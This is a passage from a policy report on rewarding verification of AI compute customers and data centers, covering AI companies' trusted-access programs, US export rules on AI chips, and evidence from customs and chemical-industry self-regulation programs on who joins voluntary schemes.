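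Their experience also suggests that a provider shouldn't promise too much. Both companies warn that approved users may still run into blocks on legitimate work. OpenAI removed access from some verified users because of a technical error in its verification process, apologized, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A provider could more realistically promise that a person will call the customer before it cuts off access, except in an emergency, and will review any suspension within a few hours. An assigned contact, like CTPAT's specialists, could help a cloud customer whose training run has stalled.

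### One verification for several providers

A start-up that compares four providers might have to prove its identity four times. If each check cost it $15,000, a single check accepted by all four would save it $45,000.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that a company approved for Anthropic's security program can already link that approval to its accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds without applying again. But Anthropic does the checking in each case, and the clouds only offer access to its models. Amazon isn't relying on a check by Google. Even within Anthropic's program, approval doesn't carry over to a company's other Anthropic accounts.

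Providers that relied on one another's checks would face two problems. First, if Google wrongly approved a shell company and Amazon then rented it 10,000 chips, each would want to hold the other responsible. Second, portable verification makes it easier for customers to leave, so the biggest providers, which gain most from keeping customers, have the least reason to accept it.

Sharing customer data among competitors can also raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. They proposed it to detect customers that split a large job among several providers to stay under a reporting threshold.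 If several providers accepted the same verification, this matching would be easier because each customer would have the same identifier everywhere. Honest customers might not mind, but evasive ones would have a reason not to join.

An independent verifier could solve several of these problems by collecting the documents and telling each provider only whether the customer had passed.

### AI companies that already verify customers

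OpenAI and Anthropic reward verification with access to models and features. Renting out chips is a different business, but in both cases a supplier asks business customers to identify themselves and offers something in return.

OpenAI introduced organization verification in 2025, first for the two models described above and soon after for a new image generator. The requirements are light. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person shows an original government identity document and may have to take a selfie. A business may also have to provide its registration details, official documents and a description of its intended use. Customers that fail or decline verification keep the access they already have. OpenAI therefore encouraged verification by withholding new products, which probably caused less anger than removing access to old ones.

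OpenAI's program for cybersecurity work has stricter requirements. Models that can find flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers, so AI companies train them to refuse some requests. Members of the program get fewer refusals. OpenAI launched it as Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. The program is now called Daybreak Access, and individual members have had to use a physical security key since October. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who don't comply return to the standard level of access, so the only penalty is losing the extra access.

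Anthropic's program is the closest to a customs program, with three tiers that ask for more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous.

| Tier | Work it allows | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software | Identity or business verification, secure logins | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attempts to break into systems | The above, plus staff background checks and proof of past work or credentials | Two weeks, but reviews currently take longer |
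| Specialized Access | Attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, to test them | The above, plus an in-depth review with the US government | None |

An applicant for a higher tier gets a lower one while it waits, if it qualifies, much as CTPAT gives new members some benefits before visiting them. Anthropic also makes some allowance for small firms. A security-testing company without a recognized accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show evidence of recent work. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, a continuing duty like a trusted trader's record-keeping.

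The companies' guides to these programs give no membership figures. Anthropic attributes the slow Red Team reviews to high demand, which suggests that many security firms think membership is worth having, though it could also mean that Anthropic has too few reviewers. At least one member, the security company ArmorCode, has advertised its verified access, as SecurityBrief US reports. Certification similarly appealed to CTPAT members that wanted to reassure their customers.

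A cloud provider would find it harder to copy the main reward. OpenAI can withhold a model that no other company sells, although a rival may have one nearly as good. But an H100 is the same chip wherever a customer rents it, and IntuitionLabs compares more than 15 providers, with prices from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft. Microsoft's service may be better, but a customer that is comfortable with a cheaper provider has little reason to hand over its documents to rent the same chip at a price that could be more than four times as high.

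### What puts customers off?

Privacy was the main complaint when OpenAI introduced organization verification. Several users objected to giving identity documents and facial images to Persona, the outside company that ran the checks, and feared that the data would be leaked or sold. One wrote in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* about canceling a recurring payment of about $10, and another planned to use a different supplier. Cloud customers could similarly distrust an independent verifier, since people willing to show their documents to a supplier may not want an unfamiliar company to hold them.

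Other users were willing to verify but couldn't, some because they could not renew expired links. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer verified a personal account first, then failed to verify the business account that mattered. A reply suggested waiting 90 days or using a different ID that had not already been used to verify another organization. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user passed the document check but didn't get access, and received no explanation or second attempt. OpenAI still does not explain individual decisions or let staff override them.

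Forums attract people with problems, so these posts can't show how often verification fails. Most of the complaints also seem to come from individuals and small firms, not companies that spend millions on compute. But one developer, who was trying to start a company alone, raised a concern that applies more widely. They were less worried about the ID check than about depending on a supplier that might shut them out without giving a reason. They said the episode had led them to line up alternatives to OpenAI, even though this would take time and energy. A cloud provider could avoid much of this concern by stating its criteria, explaining refusals and allowing appeals, although detailed explanations would also help dishonest applicants improve their next attempt.

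Companies that train AI models also worry about trade secrets. A statement of intended use can reveal that a company is about to train a large model, and roughly how large and when. The cloud provider that receives it may be a competitor. Heim and colleagues point out that Microsoft has partnered with OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic, so a start-up that hopes to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic could be describing its plans to a rival's business partner. A provider learns some of this anyway when the customer places an order, but with pre-verification it would learn sooner. Providers could reduce the problem by asking only for a broad category of use and keeping the answers from their own AI teams.

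Verification also takes time. If a provider took two weeks to check a customer, as Anthropic aims to do for its middle tier, a start-up facing an ordinary ten-day wait would get its first chips sooner by not applying. Only companies that plan ahead would benefit, and start-ups often don't know how much compute they will need next month.

### Would a provider want to slow down unverified customers?

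Whether a provider can afford to treat unverified customers worse depends on what happens to the chips if one of them walks away.

If a customer leaves during a shortage, another soon takes the chips and the provider loses very little. When chips are plentiful, they may sit idle. If the $2.2 million order goes to a rival then, the provider loses nearly all of that revenue, because it has already paid for the hardware and saves mainly on electricity. Suppose it holds unverified orders of this size for ten days and one customer in ten leaves as a result. It then loses an average of about $220,000 per order, which is more than the start-up in the example gains by waiting seven fewer days.

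A shortage of servers therefore makes customers more eager to verify and providers more willing to require it. An oversupply weakens both incentives, and providers with unsold servers will be tempted to approve everyone quickly. If they do, a voluntary program would lose its appeal just when a risky actor could most easily find a supplier.

Verification should also benefit the provider, by reducing fraudulent accounts and unpaid bills and by helping it plan capacity around what large customers intend to do. These are reasons to check that a customer is real and solvent. But a provider that designed its own program would have little commercial reason to investigate whether a paying customer might use the chips to build a dangerous model, because most of the harm would fall on other people. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed, because journalists would probably name the company whose model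 an attacker used.

Competition makes the problem worse. Heim and Egan warn that customers may move to less regulated countries if only the United States imposes checks. A provider that acts alone runs a similar risk within its own market, where customers can change supplier more easily than country. If the large providers agreed to slow down unverified customers together, none of them would lose business to the others. But competition authorities might consider that collusion, and smaller providers outside the agreement would take the orders.

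## What could governments offer, and has it worked for AI chips?

A government can offer relief from its own export licensing, which no cloud provider can do. Since October 2024, the United States has issued four major rules on how data centers abroad get AI chips. The results for vetting are discouraging so far. BIS never enforced the rule with the largest rewards, and the newest rule's clearest exemption goes to companies with US headquarters, whether or not they have been vetted.

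### What is relief from licensing worth?

A data center that needs a license for each order of chips has to wait for a decision, and BIS may refuse. A vetted data center that can receive chips without individual licenses avoids both problems. Its yearly reward is

*R* = *n* × (*t* × *k* + *r* × *L*)

Here *n* is the number of orders a year, *t* the number of days ordinary licensing takes, and *k* the cost of a day's delay. BIS refuses with probability *r*, and a refusal costs the data center *L*.

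Suppose an operator places two orders a year. Each day of delay costs it $50,000, mostly for a building with nothing in it, and a refusal costs it $20 million in lost business. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| Ordinary licensing | Cost of waiting, per order | Expected cost of refusal, per order | Yearly reward for being vetted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 10 percent refused | $3 million | $2 million | $10 million |
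| 10 days, 10 percent refused | $0.5 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| 60 days, 50 percent refused | $3 million | $10 million | $26 million |
| No license needed | None | None | None |

As with customs inspections, the reward for joining shrinks when non-members get better treatment. If BIS hired enough staff to cut the wait from 60 days to 10, the reward would halve.

An operator would need to know how long BIS takes to decide on orders like its own and how often it refuses them. The average wait across all export licenses would be a poor guide, because most licenses have nothing to do with AI chips. Because a data center without chips earns nothing, the chance of refusal may matter even more than the wait, especially to a bank financing its construction.

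### The 2024 program for data centers

BIS had already given validated end user (VEU) status to some recipients in China and India. On 2 October 2024 it opened a version for data centers elsewhere, called Data Center VEU. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers countries where the most advanced chips need a license, except China and others under a US arms embargo.

The reward covered nearly every controlled item a data center needs, not only chips. But exporters could skip the license only for the items and addresses listed in the data center's approved entry, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) pointed out. An operator that opened a second site would have to get that site approved too.

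Applicants had to give the US government a list of their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it. They also had to describe their physical and computer security, any dealings with organizations on US blacklists, and how much computing power each intended use required. Cloud providers had to explain how they controlled their customers' access. A committee of officials from several departments then decided each application and could attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power that the operator supplied to countries of concern. Approved operators also had to accept visits from US officials.

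That last type of condition made VEU status less attractive than it looks. In 2024 an ordinary data center could rent chips to Chinese companies without breaking US export rules, but an operator that sought VEU status might have had to give up that business while its competitors kept it.

The operator's own government also had to give the United States assurances about how the technology would be used. A CTPAT importer can qualify by improving its own security, but a well-run data center could fail to qualify because its government was slow to give those assurances or had poor relations with Washington.

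BIS publishes the names of approved recipients in a supplement to its regulations, but it is unclear whether any data center qualified under the 2024 terms. Applicants had little time to apply, because BIS rewrote the program less than four months later.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and a quota for most other countries. It also split Data Center VEU into two statuses.

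Universal VEU status was for companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies. One approval would let such a company build data centers in most of the world. It could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25 percent across all of them.

Companies based anywhere else, except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, were eligible for National VEU status, and each approval covered one country. An approved company could have received the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia H100s there by the end of 2027. Buyers without either status would mostly have had to share a national quota of about 50,000.

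This was by far the largest reward in any of the four rules. Under ordinary licensing, a firm risks delay and perhaps refusal, but a quota can run out no matter how long the firm is willing to wait. A company that wanted to build a 100,000-chip data center in Poland, which was not in the allied group, would have had to get vetted or find a vetted partner.

The rule also spared small buyers through an exception for low volumes, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes as covering a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million. TPP measures how much calculation a set of chips can do, and the limit equaled about 1,700 H100s. Given what customs programs show about fixed costs, the exception makes sense, because a university with a few hundred chips would never recover the cost of VEU vetting. The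 government would also learn much less about buyers below the limit, although JD Supra (2025), a site that publishes law firms' articles, notes that the exception came with notification duties.

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products" regardless of what buyers used them for or how large their clusters were. The chip makers it represents stood to lose sales, but the complaint is fair. VEU status was valuable only because the rule made chips harder to get for everyone without it. The Diffusion Rule's quotas had other purposes, but they would have had much the same effect on a firm's decision as strategic delay in Bakshi and Gans's model.

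On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them and would rescind the rule. More than a year later, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations as they stood on 26 August 2026, still set out the vetting terms for universal and national status. Both offered companies an exemption from a worldwide license requirement that BIS wasn't enforcing.

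### A better chance of approval for China

Under the third rule, exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, changed this to case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

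To get that review, an exporter must certify that the sale won't make US customers wait longer. An independent US laboratory must test the chips. The exporter must also list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China and Russia. The recipient in China must run KYC checks on its own customers, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that this requirement covers data centers that rent out computing power. According to another law firm, Fenwick, exporters must also verify that nobody will pass AI models trained with the chips to users not disclosed to BIS.

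The rule lowers *r*, the chance of refusal in the formula. If approval would be worth $20 million to a buyer and the rule raises the chance of approval from 5 to 50 percent, the rule is worth $9 million to that buyer, less the cost of meeting the conditions. But BIS promises only to consider the application, so a buyer could meet every condition and still be refused.

A buyer could also lose out because of other firms' orders. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. If US customers had received 400,000 units, buyers in China and Macau could receive 200,000 in total. Once those had shipped, careful KYC checks would not help another buyer get more.

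The reward also costs money. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* links the rule to President Trump's announcement that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue from approved sales. On a $100 million order, the exporter and the buyer would have to split a $25 million charge. Critics argue that federal law forbids such a charge.

BIS forecast that the change would bring in 100 more license applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success. This is the same reasoning as in the joining condition. BIS also estimated that the extra paperwork would total 28.3 hours a year, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate can't include the laboratory tests or the KYC checks, so it is a poor measure of the real compliance burden.

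The January rule doesn't give buyers lasting status, which is one of the main features of a trusted program. BIS decides on each license application separately, though a buyer that has already set up KYC checks should find its second application easier.

The rule was also oddly more lenient toward Chinese companies at home than abroad. BIS would review applications to send H200s to a data center in China case by case, but it still presumed denial if a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data center in Malaysia.

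### Licenses for renting out chips

The fourth rule deals with rented chips. In 2009, BIS advised that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the exporter knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to a company from a listed country. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese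 company counts as Chinese. The bureau will decide license applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, are exempt.

A data center also needs a license if it starts supplying such a customer after receiving its chips. One that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue.

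"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer and faster chip. At the 40 percent utilization assumed in the earlier example of a young AI company, 760 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. That company's 10,000 chips would perform about 13 times as many. The threshold is thus well below the scale of the largest training runs, and less than half of what the Diffusion Rule treated as low-volume. An operator can't avoid it by dividing the work between sites, because the rule adds up the TPP of data centers that share resources over a network.

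Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are unusually likely to divert them. The requirement applies even if the data center has no customers from listed countries. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the transactions.

### Do vetted data centers get any relief?

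The two exemptions in the November rule's summary depend on what the computing is for and where the recipient has its headquarters. Neither requires anyone to vet the data center. A Malaysian operator needs a license for its next order even if its security is excellent, while an American company's Malaysian subsidiary does not.

BIS has reasons to treat American companies differently. It can investigate and fine them more easily, many already have compliance departments, and the location of a company's headquarters is easy to check. But a foreign operator could earn this exemption only by selling itself to an American company, not by improving its security or learning more about its customers.

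It is less clear what has happened to Data Center VEU. The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster report that it removes most of the Diffusion Rule's provisions. The universal and national statuses came from the Diffusion Rule, so they are probably gone. The original program came from the separate October 2024 rule, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule alone would not end it. However, the November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the VEU program. An operator would be unwise to spend money on qualifying until BIS confirms what status the operator could get and whether that status would exempt it from the new licenses.

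BIS still uses advance approval elsewhere in the chip supply chain. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and one way to show this is to work with a designer that BIS has approved. The November rule narrows the options for some designers without that approval, which should make approval more valuable. BIS could also use advance approval for data centers by exempting vetted operators in the five new countries.

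### Who gets the reward, operators or customers?

All four rules control the movement of chips, so any relief goes to exporters and data centers. Companies that rent the chips get nothing directly from the government, although they may get computing capacity sooner. Yet much of the information the government wants is about these companies. It asked operators for their customers' names under the 2024 program, and it asks for lists of remote users under the January 2026 rule.

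An operator could share its reward with customers by paying for their verification. Verifying 20 large customers at $15,000 each, the figure used for the start-up in the previous section, would cost $300,000. If VEU status were worth $10 million a year to the operator, as in the first row of the table, that would be 3 percent of its reward. The operator could also let verified customers use new chips first. But a free identity check may not win over customers who dislike giving their names to the US government.

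The November rule gives operators another reason to want verified customers, even if VEU status no longer exists. An operator must know who ultimately owns a customer to tell whether that customer counts toward the threshold. A customer renting 512 H100s would use about 8 million TPP, below the limit. If the rule adds up the computing power supplied to all companies from listed countries, two such customers would together exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster calls the counting method a key issue for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

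A cautious operator will therefore ask for ownership documents from customers well below 760 chips. A start-up that has them ready should get an answer sooner than one that still has to trace its investors, and the operator gives up nothing by offering this advantage. It doesn't help a company that is secretly Chinese-owned, which would be worse off disclosing its ownership because its supplier might then need a license.

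Exporters may also put pressure on operators, as CTPAT importers do on trucking companies. The rule requires exporters to make thorough checks, and a chip seller that fears a penalty will prefer data centers with good records of who uses their machines. An outside certificate for data centers could therefore become valuable even if BIS gave certified operators nothing.

### Does ending a license requirement end the reward?

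The government's part of the reward gave operators a reason to join only while they expected to need a license. In January 2025, an operator in Poland that expected to need one under the Diffusion Rule had a strong reason to get vetted. Once BIS said it would not enforce the rule, the operator could receive chips without a license, so VEU status would have given it no licensing benefit. This is the case in the last row of the table.

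BIS may still have been right to drop the requirement. The Polish operator and its customers were better off without it. Licensing is expensive for everyone, and it would be strange to keep it only to give firms a reason to join a trusted program. But a government that removes a license requirement should expect to learn less about the data centers it covered, unless it requires the same information another way.

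The effect also varied by country. Advanced chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed a license before the Diffusion Rule, and they still do. An operator there could have gained from VEU status throughout, if it was able to get it. If few operators there joined the program, there would have to be another explanation, such as the demanding application or the need for government assurances.

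A new license requirement gives firms a reason to join a vetting program only if the government lets vetted firms skip the license. In November 2026, BIS imposed a large new burden on operators in Malaysia and four other countries. It could have used this to bring hundreds of data centers into a vetting program, but the exemption it chose does not depend on anything the operators can do.

### Do changing rules put firms off?

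An operator pays for most of its security and compliance work before it receives any reward. Suppose qualifying for VEU status costs $15 million and saves $10 million a year. The operator breaks even after 18 months if the program lasts that long.

Now suppose there is a chance *h* each year that the government will end the reward before the operator receives that year's saving. Ignoring interest, the total saving it can expect is

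*R* × (1 − *h*) / *h*

With a 10 percent chance each year, the operator expects to save $90 million in the long run and should qualify. With a 25 percent chance, it expects to save $30 million. At 40 percent, it expects to save $15 million and only breaks even. At 50 percent, it should stay out.

An operator that looked at BIS's recent record could reasonably choose a high figure. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months. In late 2025, it suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, which had been in force for only about six weeks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). In April 2026, it postponed a deadline in its scheme for chip designers with four days left.

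Firms with VEU status can also lose it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed an Intel subsidiary and the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix from the list at the end of 2025. These were chip factories rather than data centers, and the United States had strategic reasons to reconsider its exports to them. But the rule's summary mentions no breach by the three firms. An operator considering VEU status would have to allow for the risk of losing it even if it complied with the rules.

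Confusion about the current rules also weakens the incentive to join, because an exporter that thinks it doesn't need a license will see no value in being excused from one. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The requirement dated from 2023, but some companies had misunderstood what BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026), wrote that the pause in enforcement was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

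The November rule may create problems for earlier data center deals involving Chinese users. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those deals. Some operators presumably relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 when they made them. If BIS now treats the deals as violations, other firms will be slower to rely on its assurances, including a promise of easier treatment.

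This doesn't prove that unstable rules kept firms out. We have no good count of data centers that considered applying and decided against it, and the demanding application could explain the low interest by itself. Better security and customer records would also help an operator win business, so it might recover much of its $15 million that way. Data centers that already met most of the criteria, as about half of CTPAT members did when they joined, would risk much less by applying.

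Instability can also make vetted status more attractive, as insurance against new restrictions. An operator in Malaysia that already had VEU status in November 2026 might have avoided the new license requirement, if BIS had honored the status. But the 2024 program was open only to data centers in places where chips already needed a license, and Malaysia was not then one of them. To offer this insurance, BIS would have to let operators qualify before it decides to restrict their country.

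The program's legal basis probably matters too. CTPAT is written into statute, so CBP can't abolish it on its own. BIS can change its export rules without the usual notice and public comment, as Johnson (2026) noted of the November rule in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. That rule took effect three days after BIS made it public. The EU, by contrast, published its new customs code more than seven years before the old authorizations for centralized clearance expire.

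BIS has a good reason to move quickly, since a company that learns of a restriction months ahead can stock up on chips. But it could still promise more to the firms it has vetted, for example by granting VEU status for a fixed term and agreeing to withdraw it early only if the operator broke the conditions. In the example, a guaranteed two years would make qualifying worthwhile, because the operator would spend $15 million to save $20 million. During those two years, however, the government could not respond to a new worry about the operator's country by cutting off its chips.

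## When do voluntary programs fail to attract risky actors?

Even a generous and stable reward may attract only firms that were never a problem. Strict vetting tends to keep risky firms out, but if vetting is weak, they can join and benefit from the reputation that membership gives them. A program can still help an authority find risky actors that never join, but only if most legitimate firms join and someone then checks the firms that haven't.

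### What do risky actors gain by joining?

A careless firm means no harm, but it has weak locks, unscreened staff or little idea who is using its computers. A trusted program could help such a firm a lot, since the firm may need only advice and a deadline. But careless firms also have the most work to do to qualify. If the importer in the break-even example had to spend $132,000 a year on compliance instead of $66,000, it would need 1,320 containers a year to break even instead of 660. Subsidies or free training would therefore help most with careless firms.

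Some firms evade rules for profit, for example by undervaluing imports or renting chips through a shell company. Fewer inspections are worth more to such a firm than to an honest one, because any inspection could expose it. It also has more to fear from vetting.

A malicious actor, such as a terrorist group with a weapon to ship, wants to cause harm, so a shorter queue or a smaller deposit won't interest it much, though it might value the cover that membership provides. It may not need to join, because it can hide a package in a member's container or steal a verified customer's login. A program that relaxes its checks on members therefore depends on their security as well as their honesty.

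### Two opposite kinds of self-selection

Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 containers a year and 50 of them hold smuggled goods. Membership cuts its inspection rate from 6 to 2 percent, as in the break-even example, which saves it $100,000 a year in fees and delay. Customs also opens an average of two fewer of its smuggling containers a year, which saves it another $400,000 if each seizure would cost it $200,000. The smuggler therefore gains $500,000 a year if it fakes the security work, compared with $34,000 for an honest importer of the same size that pays for compliance.

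But customs visits new members within a year, and the visit might expose the smuggler. Suppose exposure would cost it $5 million.

| Chance that the visit exposes the smuggler | Expected loss | Net gain from joining in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 percent | $500,000 | None |
| 20 percent | $1,000,000 | −$500,000 |

If the chance of exposure is above 10 percent, the smuggler stays out. Members are then safer than average, even if the program hasn't changed how any of them behave, and customs can reasonably inspect them less. If the chance is 2 percent, the smuggler has a much stronger reason to join than the honest importer does, which economists call adverse selection. Customs would then inspect the wrong firms less.

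Vetting also has to test for the relevant risk. A visit that checks fences and container seals may not reveal that a firm lies about the value of its goods. An identity check on a cloud customer could expose a shell company, but it would do little to stop someone who gives a real name and plans to misuse the chips.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a well-studied case of weak vetting. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt them. But members set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress, and the program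 required no outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no one.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry, using data on about 1,500 firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, they added up reported releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than they predicted from its size and line of business.

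Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. The average firm had about a 9 percent chance of belonging in 1990. From the paper's coefficients, I calculate that the chance would have been about 12 percent for a firm whose emissions were one standard deviation higher, given its size and business, and about 20 percent for a firm whose lines of business were one standard deviation dirtier. Large companies and well-known brands also joined more often. The program therefore included both firms with a good name to preserve and firms that could use protection from critics and lawsuits.

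However, the association dates back to 1872, so most of the 1990 members had presumably joined before Responsible Care existed. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than outsiders, but so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no sign of a surge of dirty firms joining. The study is therefore better evidence that weak vetting fails to keep dirty firms out than that it attracts them.

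Members did not cut their emissions faster either. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. Compared with similar plants, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

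Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that Responsible Care covers more than toxic releases. In a separate study, all 16 member companies had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. The program may have improved how members' business partners behaved more than how members ran their own plants.

### Did the program fail, or did it enroll harder cases?

Firms that joined Responsible Care might have found pollution unusually hard to cut, in which case their slow progress would be weak evidence about the program's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001.

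Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join the program, then checked whether predicted membership went with lower pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more willing to join, but it shouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. This method works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, so they tested for signs of that. About a quarter of the plants belonged to firms with no other plants, and for these they had to rely on other predictors, such as earlier membership of the trade association.

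On average, Responsible Care did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. The industry's average was falling by 6 percent a year, so joining would have offset about a year of progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared their estimates with and without a correction for which firms chose to join, and concluded that those firms did tend to have more difficulty reducing pollution. But this didn't explain the program's poor results, because the program still showed no benefit after the correction.

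### Does expelling members change who joins?

Delmas and Keller (2005) note that most voluntary environmental programs have no explicit sanctions for members that benefit from the program without doing the work. To see whether sanctions matter, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs, using data on more than 4,000 chemical, textile, and pulp and paper firms. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one program, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided attracting dirty firms had a record of expelling members that didn't comply.

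Four programs are too few to show that expulsion caused the difference, especially since they came from different industries and their members had different reasons to join. But the pattern is what we would expect from the smuggling example if a record of expulsions makes a dirty firm think it will be caught.

Nash describes expulsions from the trade association for chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them. In 1995 the association removed three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require audits at members' sites, and it later removed nine companies that refused them. By April 2000 auditors had completed more than 120 reviews, and only three companies had done badly enough to need a second. The firms with the most to hide may have been among those removed, although some could have objected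 only to the cost.

Expulsion protected the association's reputation, but it didn't make the expelled firms safer. They could go on selling chemicals, and the association refused to publish their names, so regulators and customers couldn't easily use its findings. Similarly, if a compute verifier kept its refusals secret, a rejected customer could apply to another provider, which wouldn't know about the refusal.

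Trade associations also depend on their members' dues, so they lose money when they expel firms. The distributors' association was stricter partly because chemical manufacturers were already auditing its members and wanted proof of good practice. If a company verified cloud customers and charged each applicant a fee, it would face a similar temptation to pass them.

Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification. The pollution studies cover years before those changes, so they can't show whether stricter checks improved the mix of members or their behavior.

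King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. The nuclear power industry's program had the threat of regulation behind it. Its safety institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A plant could not escape the regulator by resigning from the institute.

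### A program with no official enforcement reward

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary program called 33/50, named for its goals of cutting releases of selected toxic chemicals by 33 and then 50 percent. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral". According to Innes and Sam (2008), the agency said in 1992 that it would not give extra scrutiny to companies that stayed out or relief to companies that joined.

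In this report's terms, the official reward was zero. Firms could still gain in other ways, and the earlier studies that Innes and Sam review found motives including green marketing and possible legal liability. Larger firms were more likely to join, which makes sense because a company with a famous brand has more to gain from good publicity than a small supplier whose customers have never asked about its emissions.

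A promise of neutrality also limits what an authority can learn from a program. If the EPA kept its promise, it couldn't inspect a company sooner because the company refused to join. The agency might have enrolled hundreds of companies and still chosen its inspections as before. Its later program, Performance Track, did offer regulatory rewards.

### Are CTPAT members safer?

CTPAT vets its members more thoroughly than Responsible Care did, so we might expect risky firms to stay out. At first glance, the figures in GAO's January 2026 audit support this. About 480 of almost 11,000 members, or 4 percent, were involved in a security incident in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, and two-thirds of those had only one. Members were involved in about 2,200 of the roughly 215,000 incidents that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain, or 1 percent.

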